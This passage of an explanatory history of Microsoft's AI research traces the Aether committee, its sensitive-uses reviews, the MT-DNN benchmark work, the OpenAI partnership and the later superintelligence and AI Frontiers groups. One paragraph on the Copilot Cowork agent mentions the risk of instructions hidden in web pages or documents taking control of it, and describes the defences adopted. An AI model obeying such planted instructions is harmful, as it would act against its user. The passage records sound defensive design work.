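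In 2023 Microsoft drew more attention by closing its Ethics & Society team, which was separate from Aether. Crampton replied on Microsoft's blog that the company had first moved some of the team into user research and design groups, and that the final closure affected seven people. She argued that specialists do more good inside product groups, and said nearly 350 people at Microsoft worked on responsible AI, 129 of them full time.

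Those numbers are evidence against the charge that Microsoft was abandoning the work. Another worry remains, that an ethicist inside a product group depends on that group's managers and may find it harder to object to a release.

### Aether as an adviser

With the reviews gone, Aether concentrated on new problems the rules did not yet cover. In one 2019 project, it looked for ways to certify where a picture or video came from and whether anyone had altered it. This led to Project Origin, which Microsoft founded with the BBC, CBC and the New York Times, and later to the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity. The coalition's standard attaches a verifiable record of origin to a file. The standard is probably Aether's most visible result outside Microsoft, and deals with the fakes Shum had warned about.

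Aether also runs what it calls Laser studies, in which experts from across the company spend weeks or months on one emerging technology. They studied GitHub Copilot, which writes computer code, and OpenAI's language model GPT-4. The experts looked at what the systems could do, identified behavior that might cause harm, and recommended safeguards and further research. According to Horvitz's website, the product teams received guidance months before either system became generally available.

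Crampton described similar work on a model that OpenAI sent in the summer of 2022. She told Chambers that Microsoft immediately assembled testers to probe the "raw model", meaning the model before Microsoft added its own safeguards. Early access is valuable because a team can still change its design. But Horvitz's page gives no example of a feature that Microsoft changed or delayed because of a Laser study, so it is hard to judge how much influence the studies had.

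### The review and Aether in 2026

The sensitive-uses review has become much busier. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026) counts more than 1,900 submissions since 2019, over 450 of them between July 2025 and June 2026. More than 30 percent of that year's cases involved AI agents (which carry out tasks on a user's behalf) or similar systems.

One was Copilot Cowork, which can send email and manage a calendar, much like the assistant Shum had hoped in 2017 would move meetings for people. The reviewers worried that someone could hide instructions in a web page or document to take control of the agent. Cowork's developers made it treat outside material with caution and warn the user of suspected attacks. It must also get the user's approval before it sends or changes anything, unless the user has already given permission. Microsoft released it to a limited group in March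 2026 and more widely in June.

The three criteria are the same as in Aether's early days, but Microsoft seems to interpret them more broadly. It reviewed Cowork because the system could act on its own, although an office assistant does not obviously risk injuring people or threaten their legal status or human rights. Copilot Health, which answers medical questions, fits the criteria more clearly. It asks follow-up questions because a user with calf pain, for example, might not think to mention a recent long flight.

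Aether's own position is less clear. In 2023 it had a place on the Responsible AI Council, which Smith chairs with Kevin Scott, the chief technology officer. The 2026 report describes oversight by the Council, leaders in each division and a board committee, but does not mention Aether in that chain. Microsoft's website still listed Aether as an advisory body that spring, according to ConductAtlas' *Aether Committee and Office of Responsible AI Governance*, an entry in an automated tracker of company policies. According to the tracker in June, Microsoft did not disclose how much authority Aether and the office had or how they made decisions.

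Microsoft has responded to demands for openness mainly with an annual transparency report, which it promised in *Governing AI* in 2023. The reports explain the review process far better than Horvitz's brief remarks in 2018. But their totals are for cases submitted, so outsiders cannot tell from them how often the reviewers refused.

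## What became of the lab and its aim

Microsoft Research AI seems to have kept its name for only a few years, and its best-documented results were in language. Microsoft continued to pursue general AI afterward, at first mostly through OpenAI and later through a new division outside Microsoft Research.

### Results in vision and language

The lab's Deep Learning Group had an early success in the sort of work Shum and Horvitz wanted. It won the 2017 Visual Question Answering Challenge with the University of Adelaide and the Australian National University, according to Microsoft Research's *Deep Learning Group* (2020). Systems in this contest answer questions about photographs, such as what color someone's umbrella is, so they need both vision and language. The lab deserves little credit, because the contest took place in the summer of the launch and the team must have done most of the work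 earlier.

A better test of the lab came in 2019 with the General Language Understanding Evaluation (GLUE), a set of nine English-language tasks. In one, a system judges whether a film review is favorable, and in others, whether one sentence follows from another. On 6 June a Microsoft system called MT-DNN averaged 87.6 on GLUE, just above the 87.1 estimated for people. The result was at least partly the lab's, since two of the four researchers Microsoft named, Xiaodong Liu and Jianfeng Gao, were from Microsoft Research AI. The other two were from Dynamics 365 AI, which worked on business software.

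MT-DNN started from BERT, a Google model that had learned about language by filling in missing words in large amounts of text. Developers usually trained a separate copy of BERT for each test. In *Multi-Task Deep Neural Networks for Natural Language Understanding*, Liu, He and colleagues (2019) described training one network on all the tests together. The tests shared the lower layers, which turn a sentence into numbers, but each had its own small layer above them to produce the answer. Training mixed examples from all the tests so that each test could improve the shared layers. The researchers compared this to a skier who finds it easier to learn skating, much as Shum had written about a car driver and a van.

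By February 2019 the method had raised BERT's average score from 80.5 to 82.7. Most of the gain came from a test with 2,500 training examples, where the score rose from 70.1 to 81.4. On film reviews, with 67,000 examples, it rose by less than a point. This pattern suggests that the network applied what it learned from one test to another. The two tests were probably similar, though, since the small test and a much larger one, with 393,000 examples, both require judging whether one sentence follows from another.

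To reach the 82.7 score, the researchers also trained the shared network further on each task separately. Without that step it still averaged 81.7, so one network could do nine tasks about as well as nine specialized ones. This was a modest step toward general AI, but the network needed more examples and another output layer before it could attempt a tenth task.

The hardest GLUE test required common sense. One of its sentences is "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence," and the system has to work out who "they" are. If "feared" becomes "advocated", the answer changes from the councilmen to the demonstrators. People scored 95.9 on this test, while MT-DNN scored 65.1 in February, no better than always giving the most common answer.

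The team then built a method just for this test. The method compared the meaning of the pronoun with that of each person or group it might refer to, and the score rose to 89.0. Since the nine tests count equally, this gain alone added about 2.7 points to the average, more than half of the rise from 82.7 to 87.6 that took MT-DNN past the human score.

The human score was also easy to beat on some tests. On a test of whether two questions mean the same thing, people scored 80.4 on one measure and the February version of MT-DNN scored 89.6. People probably understood the questions, but the system had trained on 364,000 labeled pairs and learned what the labelers counted as a match.

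A later version scored 89.9 on the benchmark, according to *State-of-the-art Results on GLUE Benchmark*, a collaborator's web page that credits Microsoft Research AI and Dynamics 365 AI. The previous leader, Google's T5, had scored 89.7 with 11 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network. Microsoft's system had 356 million, about a thirtieth as many. Its new training method penalized the network if a tiny change in the input changed its answer.

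Microsoft later reported that Bing's engineers had used the main ideas from the GLUE work in their own model, which improved the search engine's answers and captions.

### Shum's departure and the end of the lab's name

In November 2019 Microsoft confirmed that Shum was leaving. Kevin Scott, the chief technology officer, immediately took over Shum's responsibilities while keeping his own. GeekWire reported that Shum would leave on 1 February 2020, but according to his Microsoft biography he held his post until 1 March. He may have stopped work on the first date and formally left on the second, though neither source explains the difference.

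Horvitz left his post in March 2020 to become Microsoft's first chief scientific officer. GeekWire quoted him as saying the job was to provide "cross-company leadership" on science and its effects on society. He already did similar work at Aether. Peter Lee became head of Microsoft Research.

Thurrott's *Microsoft Appoints First Chief Scientific Officer, Unifies Research Groups* presented the appointments as part of a larger reorganization. A CNBC summary on Microsoft Research's news page said that Microsoft was unifying parts of its research organization under one person. Horvitz and Lee had each overseen some of the labs in 2017, but Lee now oversaw all of them, and neither founder of Microsoft Research AI was running it.

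Microsoft seems never to have announced that it was closing the lab. It was still using the name in a June 2019 post about GLUE. Johannes Gehrke directed Microsoft Research Redmond from 2020 to 2023, according to Microsoft. With one director for all of Redmond, Microsoft had less need for a separate AI lab there.

By January 2021 DeBERTa, another language model, had passed the human score on SuperGLUE, a harder successor to GLUE. One SuperGLUE question asks why a child became immune to a disease, and the system must choose between avoiding exposure and getting a vaccine. Answering takes some of the common sense that Shum had found missing, and Microsoft described the problem as easy for people and hard for a machine. Synced's *Microsoft DeBERTa Tops Human Performance on SuperGLUE NLU Benchmark* (2021) credited the model to Dynamics 365 AI and "Microsoft Research", not to Microsoft Research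 AI, whose name such a result might once have carried.

That credit is weak evidence, because Liu and colleagues also gave their affiliation as "Microsoft Research" in their 2019 paper, when Microsoft Research AI certainly existed. Later pages from Microsoft Research are clearer: *Adaptive Systems and Interaction Group* listed Horvitz's group under the Redmond lab by April 2024, and the May 2025 list of labs did not include Microsoft Research AI. The name most likely fell out of use in 2020 or soon afterward, as the Redmond lab absorbed the AI lab's groups.

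The Deep Learning Group still exists at the Redmond lab. That lab is now one of four under Lili Cheng, according to Microsoft's *Lili Cheng*. The summary attached to the group's web page still gives the group's purpose as advancing deep learning "to achieve general intelligence", but the page's current text is about models that reason, act and collaborate with people.

### OpenAI and the "sparks" paper

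In July 2019, weeks after the GLUE result, Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI, whose stated purpose was to build artificial general intelligence (AGI). OpenAI agreed to run its work on Microsoft's cloud.

Scott had explained the attraction on 12 June, in an email to Nadella and Bill Gates that became public in 2024 through a US antitrust case against Google. He wrote that Microsoft was several years behind in large-scale machine learning. Its engineers had needed about six months to train their own version of BERT because their computing systems were inadequate. MT-DNN had passed the human score on GLUE six days before the email, but its developers had started from the copy of BERT that Google had released for free.

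OpenAI later gave Microsoft early access to GPT-4, the language model it released in March 2023. Sébastien Bubeck and 13 colleagues at Microsoft Research, including Horvitz, Lee and Gehrke, published their tests of it that month as *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*. They claimed that GPT-4 could reasonably be viewed as an early, incomplete version of AGI.

Standard tests may appear in a model's training data, so the researchers invented unusual tasks. In one, they asked for a stable way to stack a book, nine eggs, a laptop, a bottle and a nail. GPT-4 suggested arranging the eggs in a three-by-three square on the book and laying the laptop on top. For another, GPT-4 wrote code that drew a crude but recognizable unicorn. The researchers then removed the horn from the code, and GPT-4 put it back in the right place. They also reported failures, including mistakes in simple arithmetic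 and trouble with tasks that required planning the whole answer before writing the first word.

Critics mostly objected to the quality of the evidence. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, complained that OpenAI had not disclosed what GPT-4 was trained on, so outsiders could not tell whether it had solved a problem or remembered the answer. Maarten Sap of Carnegie Mellon University told The New York Times that big companies were using the format of a research paper for publicity. The researchers called their own approach somewhat subjective and informal, and they had tested an early version of GPT-4 that the public could not use.

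Marcus's objection is strong against high scores on published exams but weaker against the task of stacking eggs and a laptop. Sap also had reason to be suspicious, since Microsoft had by then invested billions in OpenAI. As in 2017, there was no agreed test for general intelligence, so how much of it the researchers saw depended partly on which tasks they chose. But GPT-4 could clearly do far more kinds of tasks than MT-DNN, without needing a new set of training examples for each.

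### The superintelligence team

Microsoft had started a lab for more general AI, but then agreed to leave the larger goal to its partner OpenAI. Axios' *Microsoft launches "Humanist Superintelligence" push* reported that the companies' earlier contract had prevented Microsoft from pursuing AGI, though it kept developing smaller language models and systems for images and voice.

In March 2024 Nadella created a division, Microsoft AI, under Mustafa Suleyman, who had co-founded DeepMind and the startup Inflection. Karén Simonyan became its chief scientist. Microsoft (2024) said the division would focus on Copilot and the company's other consumer AI products and research, so it was not at first an effort to build general AI.

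That changed after Microsoft renegotiated the OpenAI contract. In November 2025 Suleyman announced a superintelligence team inside Microsoft AI. People use "superintelligence" for AI that equals or exceeds human intelligence across many fields, a much more ambitious goal than Shum's in 2017. Suleyman wanted the system to remain "subservient to humans" and expected the team to need a year or two to produce models as good as the leading ones.

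Suleyman was more willing to talk about limits than Shum, who had not wanted to slow AI down. He told Axios that he and his colleagues were "accelerationists" but that progress "can't be subject to no constraints". He also said the team was pursuing recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help make themselves better. This is harder to limit than anything Shum discussed, and Suleyman acknowledged that deciding when to let systems learn on their own was difficult.

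By August 2026 Ali Farhadi was leading the team. Foley (2026), in *Microsoft 2.5*, reported that Farhadi wanted Microsoft to build its own leading models and adapt them to particular industries, and that the long-term mission was self-sufficiency. Microsoft was again trying to build general AI itself, seven years after it first invested in OpenAI.

### AI Frontiers and the argument over scaling

Microsoft Research had meanwhile started another AI lab with a similar name, Microsoft Research AI Frontiers, in October 2023 (Microsoft Research, 2024). Microsoft does not describe it as a continuation of the 2017 lab, although the new lab's director, Ece Kamar, also appeared on the list of researchers in Horvitz's group.

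John Langford, one of the founders, explained its origins in a blog post on 6 November 2026, *The End of AI Frontiers* (Langford, 2026). He wrote that after ChatGPT came out, one researcher with a clever idea could no longer compete with the large, well-supported groups that other organizations put on a problem. A person working alone would finish late, and could not build systems strong enough for a comparison to show that the idea was any good. Jack Clark had made a similar complaint in 2017.

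AI Frontiers had about 50 people, half as many as Microsoft Research AI had at its launch. Much of their work was on agents, and it included AutoGen, software for getting several agents to work together, and Fara, a model that operates a computer for its user. The lab also developed Phi, a family of small language models. Langford said the lab often ran short of computing power, but he thought it was doing pioneering work for its size.

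Langford and some colleagues in New York were looking for better ways to build and train models. One of their designs, the Full Bandwidth Transformer, feeds results back through the network to get more out of a model of a given size. EconoTimes' *John Langford Says Microsoft AI Reorganization Clashed With His Research Priorities* (2026) described tests in which billion-parameter models with this design did as well or nearly as well as standard models trained on about 50 percent more text.

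In early September 2026, Microsoft moved AI Frontiers into Microsoft AI. Langford saw a case for combining the two groups because each was ahead in some areas. But he found that the leaders from Inflection believed in scaling, meaning larger models and more data, and were "aggressively not" interested in research. In practice, most of the work was collecting and refining data. He also thought they did not want his group, and he could not get its ideas seriously considered.

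Langford accepted that larger models are better and that the returns from scaling are easier to predict, but he objected to giving up research for it. He pointed to experiments at the Chinese company ByteDance, which suggested that a variant of the Full Bandwidth Transformer might match a model twice its size. If so, it could save a great deal of money in an industry with nearly a trillion dollars of investment. That is a good reason to test the idea at full scale, but the evidence so far does not show that the savings would continue in the largest models.

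Microsoft Research gave a much more positive account in an update on 14 September. It said that AI Frontiers would keep the "same goal" of advanced research on agents and models, and called Microsoft AI "a natural fit" because of its focus on humanist superintelligence.

Microsoft published this statement of its intentions within days or weeks of the move. Langford's account is more useful on what happened next, because he was describing it, though he had lost the argument and was explaining why he quit. He wrote that the other founding leaders seemed to have reached a similar conclusion, yet EconoTimes found Kamar still listed as director in mid-November, so the title of his account may be an overstatement. The original group had largely broken up, by his account, but Microsoft could still continue some of its work under the same name.

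Langford also decided against returning to Microsoft Research because he doubted that anything he invented there would be used. Shum had merged research with product teams in 2016 to solve this problem.

### Shum's missing abilities in late 2026

Shum wrote in 2017 that computers could not use knowledge from one task in another or understand the world with common sense. The leading systems of late 2026 can do much of both. One model can read a contract, write a program, explain a medical result and take on an unfamiliar job that a user describes in ordinary words. It can tell who "they" are in the sentence about the councilmen without a special method for pronouns. Agents such as Copilot Cowork also act on what they understand, as Shum had hoped. They remain less dependable than a capable person over long jobs and worse at learning from experience as they go. A child, Shum's standard of comparison,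 knows far less than these systems but keeps learning all day from what it sees and touches. In July 2026 AI Frontiers' web page still listed reliable agents and agents that "learn, reason, and adapt across tasks" as research goals.
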